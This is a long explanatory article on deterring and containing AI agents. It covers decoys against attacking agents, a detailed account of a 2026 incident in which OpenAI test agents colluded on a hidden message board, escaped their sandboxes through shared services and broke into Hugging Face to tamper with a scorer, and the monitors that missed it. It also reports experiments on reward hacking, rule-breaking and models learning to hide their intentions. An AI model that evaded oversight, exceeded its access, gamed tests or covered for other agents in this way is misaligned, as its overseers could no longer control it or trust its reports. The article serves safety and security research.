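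Thinkst, a company that sells decoys, has tried a more active kind. Its *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a fake web service that offers to help any agent that contacts it and asks the agent questions in return. Every attacking agent in the company's own tests triggered the alarm. One agent gave an identifying key that it had made up, so defenders can trust the alarm more than the agent's answers about itself.

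### Decoys that waste time or stop the attack

Some decoys are meant to slow the intruder down after the alarm. In an early experiment, *Perry* (2025) found that an attacker using Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 30 with them, spending about 90% of its commands on the decoys. This looked promising, but two successes are too few to settle much. If decoys made no difference, both would still fall in the ten runs without them about 6% of the time.

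Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports a much larger test, with 773 attacks by seven models on a cloud network. The network already had ordinary decoys that raise an alarm, and Tracebit added nine kinds designed to waste the attacker's time or mislead it. Without the additions, 70 of 71 attacks reached at least one objective, such as reading protected data, compared with 13 of 70 when all nine were in place.

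One of the nine gave the attacker encrypted files that it had to crack. This slowed GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, from an average of 4 minutes to reach the first objective to 31, but all ten attacks still succeeded. The extra 27 minutes would help a defender who can respond in ten minutes, but not one who needs six hours.

Misleading the attacker was more effective against some models. A false security report described real targets as decoys, and some agents believed it and left those targets alone. For four of the models, the report alone reduced successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Such a report may stop working once attackers learn about it.

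Tracebit, which sells decoys, stopped its tests after two hours, so any attack that needed longer counted as a failure. It also found that more capable models were harder to deceive. GPT-6 Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs against all nine techniques, although its average cost rose from $5.55 to $21.77. Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have ample time and money and can run many attempts in parallel. A fourfold increase in model fees would hardly matter to someone expecting to steal data worth thousands of dollars.

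Decoys can also contain text that triggers an AI model's safeguards, so that the agent refuses to continue. In 152 attacks by five models, Tracebit found that such decoys reduced the share in which the attacker gained full administrator rights from 57% to 5%. But Schneier (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that this works only against models with such safeguards, and he expects more attackers to use locally run models without them.

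Attackers can also prepare for ordinary decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a hacking agent that correctly identified decoy systems in 97% of cases when its instructions described what to look for, and in 19% when they did not.

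## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

Researchers had told the AI agents in these experiments to attack. In July 2026, without being told to, about 700 agents taking a security test at OpenAI joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were acting against their operators, as AI control researchers had feared, but mainly because they hoped to pass the test.

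### The test and the message board

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent is given software with a specified flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI uses the test to measure how well its models can hack, so it switches off the safeguards that would normally block hacking. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant the agents to work alone.

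OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from July 7. Some discovered they could leave notes for one another on an internal service that their sandboxes shared. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the transcripts. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the service as an unauthorised message board by July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

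Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce the right flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. But according to the paper describing ExploitGym, a judge also checks how an agent got its flag. The agents had read the paper and expected to fail this check, so they looked for ways to learn how the scorer worked or to alter the records they thought it would read. Some hoped to find clues in private data at Hugging Face.

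Wijk and colleagues used AI models to classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 aimed to get access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 aimed to get a solution or records of other agents' work. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from controlling one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its flag.

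### Why the obstacles did not hold

The agents faced sandboxing, network restrictions, access controls and, at Hugging Face, restricted datasets and checks for automated visitors. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, which looked like a hard barrier, but they depended on shared services with wider network access, which gave the agents an indirect path out. OpenAI concluded that blocking a program's direct access isn't enough when it can reach other systems that have access.

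Much of the protection depended on agents giving up on cheating, and many had no good reason to. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% are impossible to solve in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Tedious obstacles discourage cheating partly by making honest work look easier, but an agent with an impossible task can't succeed by working honestly.

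The agents also had plenty of time. OpenAI gave some of them far more reasoning tokens than its public products allow, and found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board. Wijk and colleagues published a timeline of 1,206 agents that shows a similar pattern. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) calculates from this timeline that agents that joined the attack had a median of 26.2 hours left to run when they first read the board, compared with 6.8 hours for those that never joined.

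Part of this gap exists because some agents' runs had ended before the attack began to grow quickly. Of the 704 agents whose runs ended after late morning on July 11, 88% took part, compared with 13% of the 502 whose runs ended earlier.

Sharing discoveries probably mattered even more. Suppose a network has three obstacles in a row, and each agent gets one try at each, with a 0.1% chance of getting past. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them gets past all three is about one in a million. If they share what they learn, only one agent has to find a way past each obstacle. The chance that at least one does is 70% for each obstacle and 34% for all three.

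Graber lists six discoveries that widened what the attackers could do, roughly one for every thousand hours that agents spent on the attack. By the sixth, on the afternoon of July 11, the agents had spent about 6,500 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person. The main message board was then 65 hours old. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, but the comparison shows that an obstacle gives little protection if it only takes time to get past.

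Losing one agent also did the group almost no harm, so *L* in the attempt model was close to zero. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Some were close to the end of their runs and had little left to lose.

OpenAI had already tried to make the agents start over. After an outage on July 4, it rebuilt the shared service, which erased an earlier message board, and it also withdrew credentials and blocked known routes. Tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, and by that evening they had a new board. The research model had also kept what it learned in training, some of which took place while an earlier board was in use.

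The obstacles at Hugging Face slowed the agents down. About 30 hours passed between the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and the first command that an agent ran on the company's servers. OpenAI would have had time to step in if anyone there had known about the attack.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff and security tools had noticed parts of the problem well before the intrusion.

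| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI did not yet understand what this meant for containment |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
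| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | No alert about the intrusion | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the test |
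| July 20 | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI linked the two incidents and told Hugging Face |

The alert on July 19 came eight days after the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own research systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

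By then the intrusion was over, and OpenAI's monitoring had played no part in ending it. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at about the same time early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

People investigated the June 27 alert and correctly identified its source, but they let the test continue, so *d*, the chance of being caught and stopped, was still zero for that attempt. If each of the three warnings before the intrusion had had a 50% chance of stopping the agents for good, the chance of all three failing would have been only one in eight.

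One difficulty may have been that OpenAI expected hacking during a hacking test, so an alert could look like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident also did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although other staff had seen it in May and June.

Even on July 19, the response was slower than the attack. The alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, so the response time, *R*, was about five and a half hours. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys and took control of a machine outside their sandbox.

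In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to tell a human about the others' behaviour, and between three and six that considered it. A human conspiracy of this size would be hard to keep secret. If each of 1,200 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, at least one report would be almost certain. These findings rely heavily on transcript readings by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators found mistakes in those readings.

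### What the unused monitors would have caught

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors that might have warned it in time. These monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works and flag signs of misconduct. Before the incident, OpenAI used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

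With a day's warning, even a response as slow as the one on July 19 would have been fast enough. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, whereas on June 27 the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

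The estimate of a day's warning may be somewhat optimistic. OpenAI ran the monitors over an incident that it had already studied, and its investigators had used hindsight to make them better at spotting this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. In a test with 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 200 would produce 100 false alarms. Reviewing each one for 30 minutes would take one person 50 hours.

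These agents were also unusually open in their written reasoning about cheating and getting around automated checks. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents planning to hide from people. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have less evidence if the model left such plans out.

OpenAI is also adding other defences, including stricter isolation and tripwires that work like the honeytokens described earlier, and is training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

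### Stopping every copy at once

OpenAI could stop nearly all of these agents at once because they were copies of a single model that existed only for its internal research. A defender who catches one human attacker can't stop the others this way. By July 23 OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with that family of models and had locked away their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it.

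In the attempt model, each attempt again has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of detection. If detection stops only the attacker who made the attempt, adding attackers makes a success much more likely. If it immediately stops every copy, the copies together have the same chance of success as one attacker working faster.

| Number of attackers | Chance that at least one succeeds if detection removes one attacker | Chance that at least one succeeds if detection stops them all |
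|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 10% |

The last column assumes an instant response. If the copies can make 100 more attempts before the shutdown, those attempts alone have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. 700 agents each making one attempt an hour would make 100 attempts in less than nine minutes. OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping the test and four days to report that the whole model family was shut down.

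The column also assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each attempt. Copies of a model tend to behave alike, so if the monitor can't detect one copy's method, it may miss them all. If there were a 10% chance that the monitor could not detect the copies' method at all, persistent copies would succeed 19% of the time instead of 10%.

Quarantining one model also left others running. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part too, but OpenAI was already selling it, so quarantining it would have meant withdrawing a product. On July 19, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. On July 29, OpenAI found that one more saved version from the quarantined family was still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

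A later model may learn the same habits if OpenAI trains it similarly. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found rare cases in which agents running on several of its models had learned to communicate through improvised channels. The more serious forms of this communication became more common during the training run that contributed to the main research model.

Only the company that controls a model can quarantine it. Hugging Face could cancel credentials and block connections, but it couldn't switch off the agents at OpenAI. If criminals used an open-weight model for a similar attack, nobody could recall every copy.

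Shutting down a model is also disruptive. OpenAI paused some training of models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run for such models was still on hold in late August. Staff may hesitate to shut down a model over an uncertain alert, so a smaller first step, such as pausing a single test, makes early action more likely.

### Graber's threshold

In October 2026, Graber published a mathematical model in which the agents' belief that somebody would check their work is central. The model is a mean field game, in which many similar players each respond to what the group as a whole is doing. Each agent decides whether and when to join the attack.

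An agent that has already seen a flag it didn't earn believes with probability *p* that the scorer will check how it got the flag. If the scorer checks, the agent will fail unless it can alter or defeat the record. Attacking lets it do this at a rate *g*, which measures how far attackers can reach the record. If the scorer doesn't check, the agent already has a pass, and attacking can only hurt it, because somebody may catch it and shut it down. The agent expects this to happen at a rate *h*, its perceived hazard.

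Attacking is worthwhile at a given moment if *pg* > (1 − *p*)*h*, which is the same as

*p* > *h*/(*h* + *g*).

Graber proves that no agent in the model attacks unless its belief exceeds this threshold, calculated using the highest value of *g*. When *g* is 9, increasing *h* from 1 to 9 raises the threshold from 10% to 50%.

| Perceived hazard *h* | Attackers' reach *g* | Belief needed for an attack |
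|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | above 10% |
| 9 | 9 | above 50% |
| 1 | 5 | above 17% |
| 1 | 1 | above 50% |
| 1 | 0 | no attack at any belief short of certainty |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *h* to *g*, so cutting the attackers' reach to a ninth has the same effect as making the hazard nine times as large. Graber's *g* combines what one agent can do alone to the record with what the group can do, and the group's part grows with the number of agents on the board. If an agent alone contributes 1 and the group 8, *g* is 9. Halving the number of agents on the board lowers *g* to 5. Removing the board lowers it to 1 and raises the threshold from 10% to 50%.

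In Graber's model, agents are more likely to attack the more strongly they believe in an audit, because they have already cheated and the audit is their target. In an inspection game, by contrast, people break the rules less if they expect an inspection. Announcing that nobody would check how agents got their flags would remove the motive to attack, but it would also defeat the purpose of the test. Graber prefers to put the record completely out of the agents' reach, as in the table's last row. If attacking carries some risk, no agent then attacks unless it is certain of an audit. Graber concedes that this result is "close to definitional", since attacking no longer offers any benefit.

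The expected audit can still discourage an agent from cheating. Suppose *p* is 40%, and an agent that reads the board sees a flag it can't then pretend to have earned. Reading the board would lower the chance of passing from 100% to 60% for an agent certain to solve its task honestly, but raise it from zero to 60% for an agent with an impossible task. This fits the large share of unsolved tasks on the board.

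### Where the model fails to fit

Graber compared the model with the published timeline. With the best-fitting settings, the simplest version of the model has about 54% of agents attacking, close to the actual 57%, and participation jumps at the right time. But it has 309 agents joining in the busiest hour, compared with 100 in reality. None of the 3,454 settings that Graber solved for this version reproduces the 32-hour plateau from the afternoon of July 9 until late on July 10, when the share of agents on the board that were taking part stayed at about 22%. A simple S-shaped curve with three adjustable numbers and no theory of behaviour fits the growth in participation better than this version, which has five adjustable numbers.

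Later versions do better by letting agents hold different beliefs and by taking the times of the discoveries from the record. Agents whose belief in an audit exceeds the initial threshold (40% in the best-fitting version) attack from the start, which produces a plateau. Others join as each discovery increases the attackers' reach. The best of these versions has less than half the S-curve's error, but none matches all six features of the attack that Graber set out to explain.

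The model also doesn't explain where the discoveries came from. About a dozen agents made them, while the model describes the hundreds that responded. Once the discoveries are supplied as data, the interaction between agents adds little to the fit. The variation in the agents' beliefs matters most, but nobody measured those beliefs. Graber chose them to fit the timeline, so the fit can't confirm that the agents held them.

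The perceived hazard is just as uncertain. OpenAI did not deliberately shut down any agents during the attack on Hugging Face, so we can't tell from the timeline how the agents would have responded to a real risk of being caught.

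## Experiments on whether penalties deter AI agents

Researchers have used simulations to test how AI agents respond to penalties. As with human offenders, deterring an agent is different from stopping it, for example by refusing to allow the action. Developers can also retrain the model so that later copies behave differently.

### Crime in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared deterring agents with stopping them. They rebuilt Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a town of ten agents running on the model Grok turned violent and all of them died within four days. The new version also has ten Grok agents, each with its own character profile. Each agent takes one turn per simulated hour and can use 39 tools, for actions such as moving, talking, working and voting. Four of the tools are for crimes: punching, intimidation,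 theft and arson.

In the later studies, an agent that intimidates someone gains 80 points of Influence, which raises its wages. Victims and witnesses can report a crime, and an offender loses 210 points if a report of intimidation is proven. In one version, proof depends on witnesses and succeeds about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action, from 6.5% of the time for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In another, a signed record of every action proves any correct report. A third version has no penalties, but software blocks all four crime tools.

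At first, agents could report crimes only at the police station, and they reported few. In the next study they could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The table shows totals across five runs of each version, with one agent, Anchor, listed separately from the other nine.

| Version | Length of each run | Proven reports | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
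| No enforcement | 3 days | 0 | 152 | 39 |
| Witnesses, reports at the station | 3 days | 17 | 249 | 18 |
| Signed record, reports at the station | 3 days | 11 | 251 | 9 |
| Crime tools refused | 3 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Witnesses, reports from anywhere | 2 days | 21 | 126 | 28 |
| Signed record, reports from anywhere | 2 days | 36 | 107 | 11 |

When agents could report from anywhere, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions but kept committing crimes. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or a single turn. Anchor committed about 0.49 crimes an hour in these runs, compared with 0.42 in the earlier runs without enforcement, so the sanctions don't seem to have slowed it down.

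### Why the sanctions failed

One reason may be that the expected penalty was still smaller than the gain from intimidation. An intimidation earned 80 points, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that its expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. An agent trying only to maximise Influence would therefore have continued. Even with certain proof, agents would have had to report more than 38% of intimidations for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

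But Anchor probably wasn't weighing points. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Switching off the effects of Influence didn't clearly change the amount of crime. In the attempt model, Anchor's loss from being caught, *L*, may have been close to zero or even negative. Anchor and other offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

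The sanctions took points from an offender but left it free to act. About 31% of crimes led to a proven report with the signed record, and 14% with witnesses. If a proven report had instead removed the offender from the town, and those rates applied to each crime independently, a persistent offender would have committed about three crimes before removal with the record and about seven with witnesses. Anchor actually averaged 21 crimes per run with the record and 25 with witnesses.

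### What reduced crime

Refusing all use of the crime tools prevented every crime in the eight runs with this rule in the first two studies. Agents still made 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. The refusals also have to cover every harmful action. When a different version allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents in one run used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching.

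Certain proof may also have deterred the other nine agents. They committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 with witnesses when they could report from anywhere. They received only three sanctions in total, so they had little chance to learn from their own punishment. They may have reacted to Anchor's sanctions or to the statement in their signed-record instructions that a reported crime "is always proven". The experiment can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of telling agents about it.

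These results come from one model and only five runs per version, and the runs varied widely. In the version with the signed record and reports from anywhere, one run had 5 crimes and another had 43. Hyland-Wood and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because they designed the record system they tested, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

### Telling a model about a penalty

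An earlier experiment seems to show strong deterrence. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 10,000 people from national statistics on age, income, education and other factors. They gave each profile to a language model, described a temptation and asked what the person would do. In one scene, somebody who can't afford a luxury handbag can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away.

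For a wealthy country that the paper calls Country A, the model Qwen2.5-72B had 1.16% of people steal the bag when the prompt didn't mention punishment. Theft rose sharply when the prompt said there would be no legal consequences, fell as the stated punishment grew, and reached zero once the prompt mentioned one to two years in prison. The results for a bar fight and an offer of money for sex followed the same pattern.

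Nobody in this experiment was punished. The model was told to simulate people, made one choice for each, and had no goal of its own. Its answers therefore show that it associates prison with caution in people. Anchor, by contrast, was instructed to seek conflict and could act again after each sanction. A model can predict that a threat would deter a person and still ignore the same threat when its instructions conflict with it.

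Even the predictions about people depend on the model. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that 12% of people in Country A would commit assault in the bar scene when punishment wasn't mentioned, while Qwen predicted 0.25% and the recorded rate was 0.26%. Some descriptions of punishment changed both how likely and how severe it sounded, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models a job and told them about penalties. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but a regulation required an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200.

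When the prompt stated the requirement but no fine, ten of the models always chose a certified supplier. Adding an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. A likely audit and a $7,200 fine brought it back to 100%. The small fine seems to have acted as a price for breaking the rule, which was cheaper than complying. Five models complied every time even with the small fine.

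News that another company had been fined could greatly increase compliance. In a version that mentioned the regulation without stating the requirement, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time when the fine was small, and 92% of the time when it was also told that another company had been fined. However, when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, none of the twelve models complied more than 9% of the time under the same wording and fine. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials, but the largest changes are too big to be chance.

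### Penalties in repeated games

Economists often study punishment with a public goods game, in which cooperation helps the group but costs the individual. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a standard version with six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token put in the shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains 0.6 but the contributor loses 0.6. In the punishment version, players can then spend tokens to fine one another, and each token spent takes three from the player fined.

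The chance to punish raises contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens among people, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among the models. This doesn't show that the models ignored fines, because three of the six model sizes tended to fine players who had contributed more, which gives nobody a reason to contribute. The largest model fined low contributors more heavily, but its contributions still fell by half a token.

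The models also adjusted little to what happened during the game. Without punishment, people's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens a round as they see others holding back, while the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose. An agent that doesn't adjust its play won't learn much from a fine. These were older models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the software recorded unreadable punishment decisions as zero, so the true number of fines may have been higher.

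*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten agents competed to earn points by posting memes, and moderators could remove harmful posts. Agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a removal, compared with 34.5% after a round without one. The removals may not have caused this difference, because some models posted far more harmful memes than others and so were more likely to have posts removed.

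Unlike rule-breaking in the simulated town, posting harmful memes had a lower expected return than posting the best harmless ones. Nine of the ten agents would have earned more without harmful memes. The prompt included a warning that moderators might remove harmful posts, but not the expected returns, so the agents may simply have overestimated what harmful memes would earn.

### Copying a teammate that got caught

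A penalty for one agent could still help if it discourages the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program always failed. Agents had instructions not to cheat by tailoring their code to the tests, and to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

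Agents working in teams could read their teammates' submissions. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching cheats did not fully deter other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate "was penalized". This cut copying from 96% to 68%. Because the line mentioned both the reversal and the penalty, the experiment doesn't show which of them reduced copying.

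Grok responded much more strongly to another company's fine, perhaps because the purchasing assistant could finish its job honestly just by choosing a more expensive supplier. Vaid's agents could not pass the faulty test honestly, and they could learn how to pass it even from a rejected cheat. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position on the unsolved tasks in its hacking test.

Warnings from honest teammates sometimes worked better than penalties. When the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied it. One warning about the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

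What an agent saw on one problem affected cheating on the next mainly when the same conversation continued. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

The memory of a penalty could fade in the same way. A model's weights normally don't change while it is in use, so a new copy has no information about an earlier punishment unless its instructions or notes include it. None of these experiments gave agents a record of punishments that lasted weeks or months. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that such a record might make compliance last longer.

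### Penalties during training

A penalty during training doesn't depend on memory in this way, because it changes the model's weights. Developers often train language models with a reward model, an automated grader that scores their answers. The language model can learn to get higher scores without giving better answers. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with random audits. An audit replaced the grader's score with one from better graders and subtracted a fine if the original score had been much too high.

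One experiment kept the expected fine the same and varied how often audits happened. Auditing 20% of answers with a small fine produced a better model than auditing 2% with a fine ten times as large, by about 4 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons. Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits. This resembles the finding that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, but frequent audits also gave the model more accurate scores to learn from, which may explain part of the benefit. The trained models were small, with one to two billion parameters.

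Training can also teach a model to avoid detection. When audits targeted suspicious answers instead of random ones, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies criminology to AI incidents, compares such effects to "restrictive deterrence", in which offenders change their methods instead of stopping. It cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that penalised models for writing down bad intentions. The models learned to hide their intentions and continued to misbehave.

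A developer that retrains a model after catching it misbehaving needs evidence of misconduct that was not used in training. Otherwise, the developer cannot tell whether a fall in alerts means that the model behaves better or that it has learned to avoid the monitor.

### Penalties for the people who run agents

Hyland-Wood and colleagues argue that courts, contracts, liability and regulation still work on the organisations that run agents, even if fines don't work on the agents themselves. Whoever wrote Anchor's profile could have deleted the instruction to seek conflict, whereas no sanction on Anchor could have removed it.

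Penalties for operators require evidence that the operators can't alter. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform and kept its only log. When that organisation was honest, its software blocked every attempted crime. The researchers then had it cheat by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting the evidence and filing false reports against the other organisations' agents. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes, and the platform upheld all 55 false complaints and none of the 42 genuine ones.

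When each organisation instead checked every action against a shared record, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions. This shows how a shared record can protect evidence, but it doesn't show that penalties deter operators, because the cheating organisation was a script and faced no threat of a fine. Real operators also differ in how much they have to lose. A company with customers and assets may fear a lawsuit more than state-backed hackers fear arrest.

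A penalty on an operator can also affect an agent's choices directly. In the purchasing experiment, the company would have paid the fine, not the model. Gemini still followed the rule when the fine was large and likely, apparently because avoiding it helped keep the company's costs down. The same reasoning led it to break the rule when the fine was small.
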